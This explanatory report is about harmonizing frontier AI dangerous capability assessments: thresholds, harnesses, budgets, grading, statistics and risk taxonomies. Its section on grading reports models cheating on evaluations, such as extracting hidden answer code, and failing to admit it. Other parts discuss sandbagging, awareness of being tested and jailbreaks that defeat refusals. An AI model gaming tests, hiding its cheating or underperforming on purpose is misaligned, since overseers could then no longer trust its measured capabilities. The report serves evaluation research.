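# Harmonizing dangerous capability assessments across AI developers and countries

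## What harmonizing dangerous capability assessments means

A dangerous capability assessment is a procedure for judging whether an AI model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. It applies to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability. Developers run these assessments before they release a model, and several governments now run their own. But companies set different thresholds for what counts as dangerous, two laboratories may give the same model different tools and amounts of time, and an official who receives a result from abroad often cannot tell what the testers measured. Harmonization means making assessments similar enough, though not necessarily identical, that other people can compare the results or rely on them.

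### One assessment from start to finish

An assessment begins with a description of the threat. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual procedure. The Forum is a non-profit through which leading developers publish common practices. Developers first choose broad areas of danger, typically CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. They then work with specialists to write scenarios of how the harm would happen, and these scenarios guide the choice of tests. For instance, a model needs different skills to help someone build a weapon than to help someone steal one, so the two scenarios call for different tests.

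The cheapest method is to compare a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a score), the assessment can often stop there. If it scores higher, the developer can test for a bottleneck, meaning a skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as competence in laboratory work. The most direct method, and by far the most expensive, is to simulate the threat. Novices work through a harmless stand-in for the steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success is the uplift, or the added ability that a person gains from the model.

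OpenAI went through the whole process in August and September 2026, when it assessed the cyberattack capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) is the company's own account. OpenAI had already described the threat in its *Preparedness Framework*, which is a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Its highest level for cybersecurity, "Critical", is a capability threshold. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal by a person.

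OpenAI combined benchmarks with expert-led attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. A perfect score may reflect great skill or contamination, meaning that the model saw the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led attacks, it took over a computer through a hardened browser that only had to open a web file, and it went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

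OpenAI then compared the results with the threshold. On 7 August, after the first internal tests, the company said that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold. The threshold is defined with words such as "many" and "hardened", and OpenAI reached its conclusion by weighing all the evidence together, not from any single number. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, described the stricter aim of attaching a set of tests to every threshold and stating beforehand which results would count as crossing it.

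The last step is deciding which safeguards the model needs and when to release it. Under OpenAI's policy, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the higher Critical level also needs them during development, regardless of release plans. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to use. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and trained the model to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and it released the model on 3 September. This was 27 days after the first public alarm.

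All these figures are OpenAI's own. The company wrote the threshold, chose the tests and judged the outcome. Even outsiders who trust the figures cannot tell whether Astra would count as dangerous under another developer's policy. They also cannot tell whether a rival model that scored 80% on the same benchmark was less capable or only had poorer tools during the test. Astra's results on the fresh benchmark also need a qualification, because they come from a version with special access for defensive security work, which ordinary users do not get.

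### The parties

The developer holds the model and does much of the testing. Testing institutes, such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that evaluate advanced AI. They can draw on sensitive information about weapons and attackers, but they depend on the developer for access to the model. UK AISI asks for a version of the model without trained-in refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off, and enough time to test before release. Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, are separate from both the developer and the government.

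Standards bodies put agreed practice into writing. The best known in this field is the AI subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run together. Regulators make or enforce legal duties. Some organizations have two roles. The European Union's AI Office, for example, enforces rules on developers and contributes to the work of the testing institutes.

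### Five degrees of harmonization

These parties can bring their assessments closer together to very different extents:

1. Common terms: two teams both use "evaluation" for one set of tasks, and not for the whole testing exercise.
2. Common methods: two laboratories mark a model's answers by the same criteria.
3. Common tools: two institutes run a test in the same software, which records the model's actions in the same way.
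4. Exchanged results: an institute sends its findings to the government of another country where people will use the model.
5. Accepted results: a regulator relies on a foreign test and does not repeat it.

Some basic terms in AI testing have no agreed meaning. Ten governments, counting the EU as one, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links their testing institutes. The Network's first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), explains in a footnote that it uses "evaluation" for what others call a "benchmark", and "testing run" for what others call an "evaluation". Courtney Lang, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2024, found no consensus on how a "frontier" model differs from an "advanced" or a "general purpose" one, or on what counts as red-teaming, the practice of attacking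 a system to expose its weaknesses.

Harmonized tests need not be identical, but their results should be comparable, so that a difference between two results reflects a difference between the models and not between the tests. The Network's guide therefore calls for the same scoring for every model. It is less strict about prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may bring out little of what another can do. To find the most a model can do, testers have to adapt the test to it, which is called elicitation. They can still use the same procedure for every model. The guide advises them to experiment on a handful of tasks, tune their prompts on a further 70 to 80%, and report only the score on the remaining 20 to 30%, which they have not looked at before. Two laboratories that do this may end up with different prompts and still have a fair comparison.

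Software tools can implement such rules. Inspect, which UK AISI wrote and distributes for free, and Moonshot, from Singapore, both query models and log results, so each team does not have to write its own code and risk introducing its own errors.

The later degrees depend on the earlier ones. Suppose a foreign institute reports only "100% on ExploitBench", and a regulator must decide whether to admit the model without running its own test. The regulator needs to know what the institute counts as a success, which is a matter of terms. It also needs to know whether the model had seen the tasks in training, whether its safeguards were on and how many attempts it had, which are matters of method. Finally, it needs to know how much the harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its memory, contributed to the result. If any of this is missing, the regulator has to ask the institute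 for it or test the model again, so accepting the institute's result saves no work.

The order is not rigid, though. A team that adopts Inspect also takes on some of its vocabulary and methods along with the code. Institutes can also exchange results they cannot properly compare. A vague warning may be better than none, although the recipient can put less weight on it.

Acceptance has another problem that making assessments more consistent cannot solve. In its first year, UK AISI judged the science too young for independent tests to certify that a system is safe. The tests that matter most are also among the hardest to standardize. The Network's guide covers only tests that software scores automatically, not expert assessments, studies of human uplift, most questions about models that act on their own, or the interpretation of results. Much of the evidence that convinced OpenAI about Astra,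 such as the attacks on a hardened browser, is outside the guide's scope.

### What each party wants

Developers want less repeated testing. UK AISI planned on one to two weeks for its quickest automated tests, including checks and reporting, and several weeks for in-depth testing by experts. If all ten members of the Network each insisted on the longer tests, one after another, a developer could wait most of a year. The heads of the largest laboratories, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had each published a plan for regulation by July 2026. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three still want independent testing and a US-led body, though they disagree about the US government's role in it.

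Testing institutes and independent evaluators want fair comparisons because without them they cannot tell whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's, or one company's model more dangerous than another's. Developers also have a stake, since a company that tests thoroughly and reports candidly can look worse than one that tests lightly. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers run and score benchmarks inconsistently, which makes results harder to compare unless developers standardize carefully.

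Regulators worry that a developer that finds one country's tests burdensome could release its model first, or set up, in a country with lighter tests, since people can use a model over the internet from almost anywhere. Similar requirements everywhere would remove that incentive. Every government also wants early warning of dangerous capabilities. A capability that appears in one company's model may soon appear in others, and officials elsewhere can prepare only if they learn of the finding in terms they understand.

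These goals partly conflict. A developer saves the most when every country accepts the result of a single test, but a government worried about its own citizens' safety will want to examine the model for itself.

### From Bletchley to Paris

That tension is already present in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from a summit at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023. The leaders of ten countries and the EU took part, with the heads of developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The statement made developers responsible for devising and conducting safety tests. Governments would arrange external evaluations of models developed in their own countries and, where they could do so safely, share the outcomes with the countries where people would use those models. Those countries kept their right to protect their citizens. Participants would "work towards"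 shared methodologies, and shared standards would follow "in due course". At the summit, Britain also launched the institute that is now UK AISI.

Six months later the same ten countries and the EU narrowed the subject to science. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), issued on 21 May, calls for "complementarity and interoperability" in technical methods, meaning methods that work together but not necessarily a single method. It lists possible steps, including exchanging or jointly creating evaluations and data sets, and sharing information about what models can do. It also announces the ambition to form an international network, which the institutes founded that November.

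On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), backed by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the leaders wanted mandatory testing before release, common standards, and access to trusted evaluation for countries in every region. But the Call is not binding, and as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, it does not specify which capabilities would trigger action.

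On 9 November nine governments and nine companies, including Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government has published. They committed to a common framework with shared standards, tools and methods. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format, "to ensure comparability", and to build early warning systems. Of the five degrees, the declaration goes as far as exchanged results. It mentions safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", but no signatory agreed to accept another's test in place of its own. When BetaKit reported on the declaration in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear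 how anyone would enforce the commitments.

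## Why two tests of the same model can disagree

The signatories in Paris promised to publish their findings in a standardized format so that people could compare them. But a common format only standardizes how testers report a result. Before reporting it, they choose the tasks, the version of the model, the software around it, the computing budget and the scoring rules, and each of these choices can change the score. In one case, changing the scoring rule alone changed a model's result by a factor of more than twenty.

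### Tasks and model versions

Two tests of cyberattack capability can rank the same models in opposite orders because they contain different tasks. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks and in a cyber range. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to break into a small simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. In a cyber range, it has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2, but GPT-5.5 did better on various capture-the-flag tasks. Officials who each saw only one of these results would disagree about which model was ahead.

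Testers also need to know exactly which version of a model they have. UK AISI soon published new figures in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* after Anthropic gave it a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint completed the same range in 6 of 10 runs and a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Both checkpoints had the same name. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers face a related difficulty. Some are trying to assess a snapshot during training and then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes are small, but these techniques are not yet reliable.

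The same version of a model can perform differently depending on which company hosts it. A host may quantize the model (store its numbers less precisely to save memory) or limit how much text it can take in. The Network's guide therefore advises testers to record the host, try a few tasks first, and investigate any large gap between their scores and the developer's.

### Safeguards and tools

A model that refuses a task can get the same score as a model that can't do it. A test with safeguards on therefore shows what an ordinary user can get from the model, while a test with safeguards off shows what the model could do for someone who got around them. The Forum reports that developers keep "low-refusal" versions for testing, because even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with jailbreaks or basic further training. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and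 a "railfree" one (METR, 2026).

Testers also differ in the tools they allow. UK AISI gives models access to the open internet in its cyber tests, as its *Incident Report* explains, because it wants to know how people could misuse the models. The Network's guide, which is meant for simpler tests, recommends switching internet access off unless the test needs it, since models sometimes search for the answers online. Both policies make sense for their purpose, but the same model can score differently under each.

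### The harness

The clearest measurements of what a harness contributes come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The games test reasoning rather than weapons or hacking skills, but a harness does the same job in a dangerous capability assessment.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, originally tested every model in the same plain harness. OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly in it and published the explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that replaces old material with a summary. The score on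 the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses: its standard one and a "Provider Adapter" harness, which keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. Astra's score in the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers set. In the Provider Adapter harness, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to "none". Two laboratories that each used a different harness would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether reasoning effort matters much.

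News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older model had got its score in the standard harness. TNW pointed out the error in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that its own coverage had repeated it. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still a big improvement, but comparing scores from different harnesses made the improvement look 37 points larger.

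### Computing budget and number of attempts

Testers also have to decide when to stop a run, and they usually set a limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI estimates that the 32-step range would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it reported in *More compute, more capability* that no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. A laboratory that stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completed attacks.

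The effect of a larger token budget varies by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points to scores, though the gain varied widely. On HealthBench, which tests medical reasoning, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

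Cyberattack tests are among those where the token budget matters most. UK AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

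McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve instead of a single score. The curve shows the share of runs that succeed within each budget. If it is still rising where the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound. On UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models' curves were still rising at 50 million tokens.

The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

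1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time. One laboratory could honestly report 30% for this model and another could report 97%.

Test scores also depend on whether the model learns that an attempt has failed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit new answers within a run. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. Which rule is more realistic depends on the threat. A hacker can see at once whether an exploit works, while someone following a laboratory protocol may not find out about a mistake for weeks.

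### Grading and cheating

Software can grade some tasks by checking a fact, such as whether the model found the hidden string. For open-ended answers, testers often use another AI model as the judge, and the Network's guide advises them to compare a sample of its marks with human ones. Testers also have to decide which answer counts when a model submits more than one. McFadyen and colleagues gave a run full credit if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

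Cheating is harder to handle, and it produced the twentyfold difference. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at 50% reliability. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating runs as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours.

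Each of these rules can skew the result. Counting a shortcut as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The choice also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

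Laboratories can agree on how to score runs in which a model cheats and still disagree about which runs those are. UK AISI looked for cheating in its own cyber tests and found that every model cheated in some runs (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI used an AI monitor to search the records and warned that it may have missed some cases. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. A laboratory with a weaker monitor would miss more of the cheating and so report higher capability for the same model.

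METR also believes that the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats. If so, two laboratories with the same tasks and the same rule on cheating could get different results just because they worded the rule differently in their instructions to the model.

### Memorized answers and awareness of the test

To limit contamination, many testers keep some tasks secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on an earlier version of the puzzle test, says the organizers report leading scores only on tasks they do not publish. A model's score can differ greatly depending on which set of tasks is used. In the same standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard. The public games may be easier, so the gap does not prove that the model had memorized anything.

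Outsiders cannot repeat a test if its tasks are kept secret. But dangerous capability tests have another reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of a successful test could help someone carry out the same task in the real world. UK AISI reported in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that the Network's members have not agreed on how much to share.

A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests it is being tested. One worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. UK AISI found that models can sometimes do this when told to, but in its review of results up to 2025 it had no evidence of them doing it unprompted. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for such remarks, but a model that never mentions the test may still have detected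 it. The Network's guide calls measuring this unspoken awareness an open research question, so testers cannot yet correct a score for it.

### How much is chance?

Even if two laboratories made all the same choices, they would get somewhat different scores, because a model does not produce the same output every time. The standard error measures how far chance alone is likely to move a result. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent runs, the standard error of its success rate is

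SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the difference between two models, A and B, which testers ran separately, it is

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

In UK AISI's May 2026 results for the 32-step range, for example, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The standard errors are about 15 percentage points for Mythos Preview and 14 for GPT-5.5, so the standard error of the difference is about 21 points. The observed difference of 30 points is only 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they treat a difference as real.

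With so few runs, Fisher's exact test is more reliable than these formulas. If the models were equally capable, the nine successes in 20 runs would be divided between them at random, and a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37, two-sided). The runs alone do not show which model is better. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, UK AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If each run used its maximum of 100 million tokens, that would take at least 4 billion tokens per model.

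The same calculation applies to the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 and 6 of 10 runs. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger. GPT-5.5's count also rose from 2 to 3 between UK AISI's two reports, but a change of one run could easily be luck.

Benchmarks with hundreds of questions give more precise results, especially if testers compare two models question by question. Miller explains the method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Models tend to find the same questions hard, and a paired comparison removes this shared variation. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores on the questions, then

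SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose two models' scores each have a standard error of 3 points. The difference between the scores has a standard error of 4.2 points if they are treated as independent, but only 3 points if the calculation accounts for a correlation of 0.5 between them. Laboratories can account for the correlation only if they share results for individual questions, not just overall percentages.

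Asking a model the same questions repeatedly can make a result look more precise than it is. If testers ask 100 questions five times each, they have 500 answers, but a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. If it always repeats itself, the correct standard error is about 2.2 times the one testers would calculate by treating the 500 answers as independent. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, cites cases where the correct figure is more than three times the usual one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing that found published standard errors 40 to 60% too small in typical tests of language models, so the correct errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

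Repeating a test reduces only the part of a disagreement that comes from chance. If ARC Prize tested Astra a thousand times in each harness, the gap between the two harnesses' scores would remain.

### The same prompts or the best prompts

Testers can reduce disagreement by giving every model the same prompts, tools and budget, but they then measure how well each model performs under those conditions and learn less about what it can do. If they adapt the conditions to each model, they get closer to measuring its full ability, but the results depend partly on their skill and effort.

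This is why the Network's guide insists on comparable grading but says that how comparable the prompts and settings used to generate outputs must be depends on the test's purpose. ARC Prize's two harnesses also serve different purposes. The standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI argues for using the developer's settings because these are what customers use. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI also benefits from it because its models score much higher with those settings.

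Testing models under identical conditions can also distort the comparison. UK AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. It also found that newer models gain more than older ones from a higher limit, so the 2.5 million limit holds back the newest models most and makes progress look slower. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

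How developers should prompt a model in a dangerous capability test depends on the decision the test will inform. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same companies using two approaches. When developers compare a new model with one they already consider safe, they prompt both in the same way. When they test for a bottleneck skill, they try to draw out as much capability as a realistic attacker could, which may include further training. Using the same poor prompts for every model would not be enough for the bottleneck test, because they could miss a dangerous capability. The Forum also suggests treating bottleneck test results as valid for a limited time, since people often find better ways to draw out a model's capabilities soon after its release.

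Laboratories can follow the same tuning procedure and also agree on how much effort to spend on each model. McFadyen and colleagues say testers should also compare generations of models at matched budgets across a wide range. They caution that even under a shared procedure, a poor result may mean only that the procedure failed to bring out what the model could do. UK AISI is trying to work out a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as it gets more computing power. The Network's members have not agreed on what evaluators should do first when they cannot afford all of this.

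## Shared names for risks and types of test

Agreeing on prompts and budgets is of little use if one laboratory's "biology evaluation" is a set of multiple-choice questions and another's is a trial with human volunteers. To prevent such confusion, developers and governments use taxonomies to classify both risks (such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model) and tests (such as benchmarks, red-teaming or uplift studies). Readers need both labels, because a developer that reports only that it "tested for biological risk" has not revealed what kind of evidence it has.

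### Names for tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (December 2024) sorts tests by method and by objective. The methods are benchmarks, red-teaming, and controlled trials that compare people who have the model with people who do not.

The objective is what the testers want to learn. In a maximal capability evaluation, testers try to find the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards, and they may train it further or give it extra tools. A safeguard evaluation measures what harmful capability remains once the safeguards are in place, mainly by trying different prompts. An uplift study measures how much access to a model improves people's performance on a task, usually with a controlled trial.

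Suppose a developer asks a model the same 200 questions about pathogens before and after adding safeguards, and the score falls from 80% to 5%. Both tests are benchmark evaluations in biology, so a reader needs to know each test's objective to see that the 5% reflects the safeguards rather than the model's knowledge.

Even the label "maximal capability" overstates what a test can show. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). On the definition it cites, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Testers observe only performance, even though they want to know about competence.

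For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's biosafety taxonomy keeps the three methods but adds four subject areas: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the automation of laboratory or weapons work. It also divides hazardous knowledge into the steps of an attack, from the first idea through design, acquisition, building and release to amplifying the effects. Readers can use this scheme to find gaps in a developer's testing. If a developer has tested whether its model helps with ideas and design but not with building, the results are little evidence of whether the model would help an attacker who already has a design and is stuck in the laboratory.

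The Forum also sorted 18 published sources on biological tests by method. Twelve used benchmarks, six used red-teaming and six used controlled studies, with six sources counted twice because they used two methods. The list is not exhaustive, and it does not sort the tests by subject area, so readers cannot use it to find the steps that nobody has tested. The labels are useful because a title may not name every method a study used. RAND, a research organization, called its 2024 work on biological attacks a "red-team study", but it was also a controlled study.

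The Frontier Model Forum's categories differ between documents. Its biosafety taxonomy classes agentic tests, in which a model works through a task with tools, as a kind of benchmark, but its February 2026 report on cyber risk treats two kinds of agentic test, capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges, as separate methods. Safeguard tests are an objective in the general taxonomy and a kind of benchmark in the cyber report. A count of "benchmarks" in biosafety would therefore cover different kinds of test from a count in cyber risk.

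"Red-teaming" covers an even wider range of tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?* (2023) gives one definition, followed by examples from four companies. Microsoft had more than 20 of its own specialists explore GPT-4 freely, and later had more than 50 attack Bing chat with its safeguards on. OpenAI recruited 41 outside experts. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, whom it taught to jailbreak its models. Google DeepMind used one language model to attack another and found about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies. All four companies could truthfully say they had red-teamed a model, but an official would learn nothing about biological weapons from Google DeepMind's exercise, which looked for things like offensive content and leaked data.

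In its April 2025 report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum sorts whole assessments by the argument they support. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an earlier one. It can support release by showing either that the new model is weaker than one that was safe without safeguards, or that it is about as capable as one that specific safeguards made safe and will get the same safeguards. A bottleneck assessment supports the argument that attackers would still lack some essential skill. A threat simulation tests most of an attack directly, so it does not depend on experts having picked the right bottleneck. The Forum admits that the line between the last two is not always precise. A trial of novices in a laboratory could be either, depending on how much of the attack it covers.

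### Names for risks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four features of a risk that belongs in a safety framework: the model adds to the danger from existing tools, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to the harm, and the harm could happen suddenly or be impossible to undo. The Forum found an emerging consensus on three domains that fit: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and "advanced autonomous behavior". Every member's framework covered at least two of them. Readers can use the four features to judge whether a new risk belongs in a framework, and the three domains to find the matching part of each company's policy.

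Governments start from wider lists of risks. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out commitments for providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, who must always assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other risks, including those to public health, public security and fundamental rights, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is wider still and covers unreliable systems and effects on jobs. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) covers risks ranging from technical flaws in models to the models' effects on society.

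In the table below, "match" means the document has a heading for the risk. "Partial" means the heading covers only some of the risk, or the risk falls under a different heading. "Gap" means the risk has no heading of its own, though the document may discuss it.

| Risk | Frontier Model Forum | *Code of Practice for GPAI* | International AI Safety Report 2026 | China's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
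| CBRN weapons | Match | Match | Partial: biological and chemical | Partial: nuclear, biological, chemical and missile |
| Cyberattacks | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Loss of control | Partial: under autonomous behaviour | Match | Match | Match |
| Manipulation | Gap: some tests fall under cyber | Match | Match | Partial: under "cognitive" risks |
| Automated AI research | Partial: under autonomous behaviour | Gap: not one of the four specified risks | Gap | Gap |

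The four documents agree most closely on cyberattacks, and all of them also cover loss of control and at least some CBRN weapons. The Forum's explanation is that countries generally recognize the dangers that safety frameworks address, some of which already fall under international law, while culture may shape how people see other AI risks. The gap on manipulation fits this explanation, because governments disagree more about what counts as improper influence on opinion than they do about nerve gas.

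Some of the gaps are only differences in classification. The Forum has no domain for manipulation, but its cyber report includes tests of whether a model can persuade a victim to open a malicious attachment. An EU official looking for evidence on manipulation would have to know to look there. The Forum has also classified automated AI research in two ways. Its April 2025 report lists it as a main focus of testing and separately mentions deception, which some developers also assess. Two months later, the Forum put self-improving systems and systems that act against human intentions in the same domain.

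Firms can also use the same heading for different risks. All six members of the Forum name advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but Meta includes large-scale fraud and scams under that heading, while OpenAI's definition concerns breaking into computer systems. The firms also choose different tests. The Forum found that its members cited nine cyber benchmarks, seven of which were cited by only one firm.

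### What "uplift" measures

"Uplift" appears in test names and threshold definitions, and it can refer to at least four different measurements. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how documents from four organizations used the word. RAND used it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. UK AISI used it for help that bad actors could get with harmful tasks. Anthropic used it similarly, with a focus on CBRN weapons, but gave no method for measuring it. OpenAI, which seldom used the word, applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participants.

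The result also depends on the comparison group. In the Forum's example, one group has the model and the other only web search. But web search gets better, and people can now download capable models for free. As of June 2025, Anthropic's first assessment of a model, before safeguards, used a fixed baseline from 2023. Microsoft compared a model with currently available tools, including downloadable models, and Meta asked whether a model enabled anything that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not.

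Suppose 20% of novices can complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2023, 30% with today's tools, and 36% with a new model. The uplift is 6 percentage points over today's tools, which is what this release adds, and 16 points over the 2023 tools, which is how far the danger has grown since then. A developer that looks only at the lower figure may miss what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add a little and the total becomes large.

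People describe some work as evidence of uplift even though it has no comparison group. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises tend to end once the model produces harmful content, and that reports on them rarely measure what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools. Such an exercise can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but not whether those answers help anyone more than a search engine would.

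The word "uplift" also implies an improvement, but the effect of a treatment in a trial can be positive, zero or negative. For example, novices who trust a model's wrong advice could do worse than novices without the model. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore treats "uplift" and "treatment effect" as different terms.

### Attempts at a common glossary

A glossary would have to reconcile very different uses of the same word, such as "evaluation". In the Network's guide it means a single benchmark. The Forum uses it for any structured test of a model, including a trial with people, and reserves "assessment" for the whole procedure. In the EU Code, "model evaluations" refers to a range of methods for assessing risk. An agreement to "share evaluations" could therefore require a signatory to hand over either a set of questions or the results of a month of expert testing.

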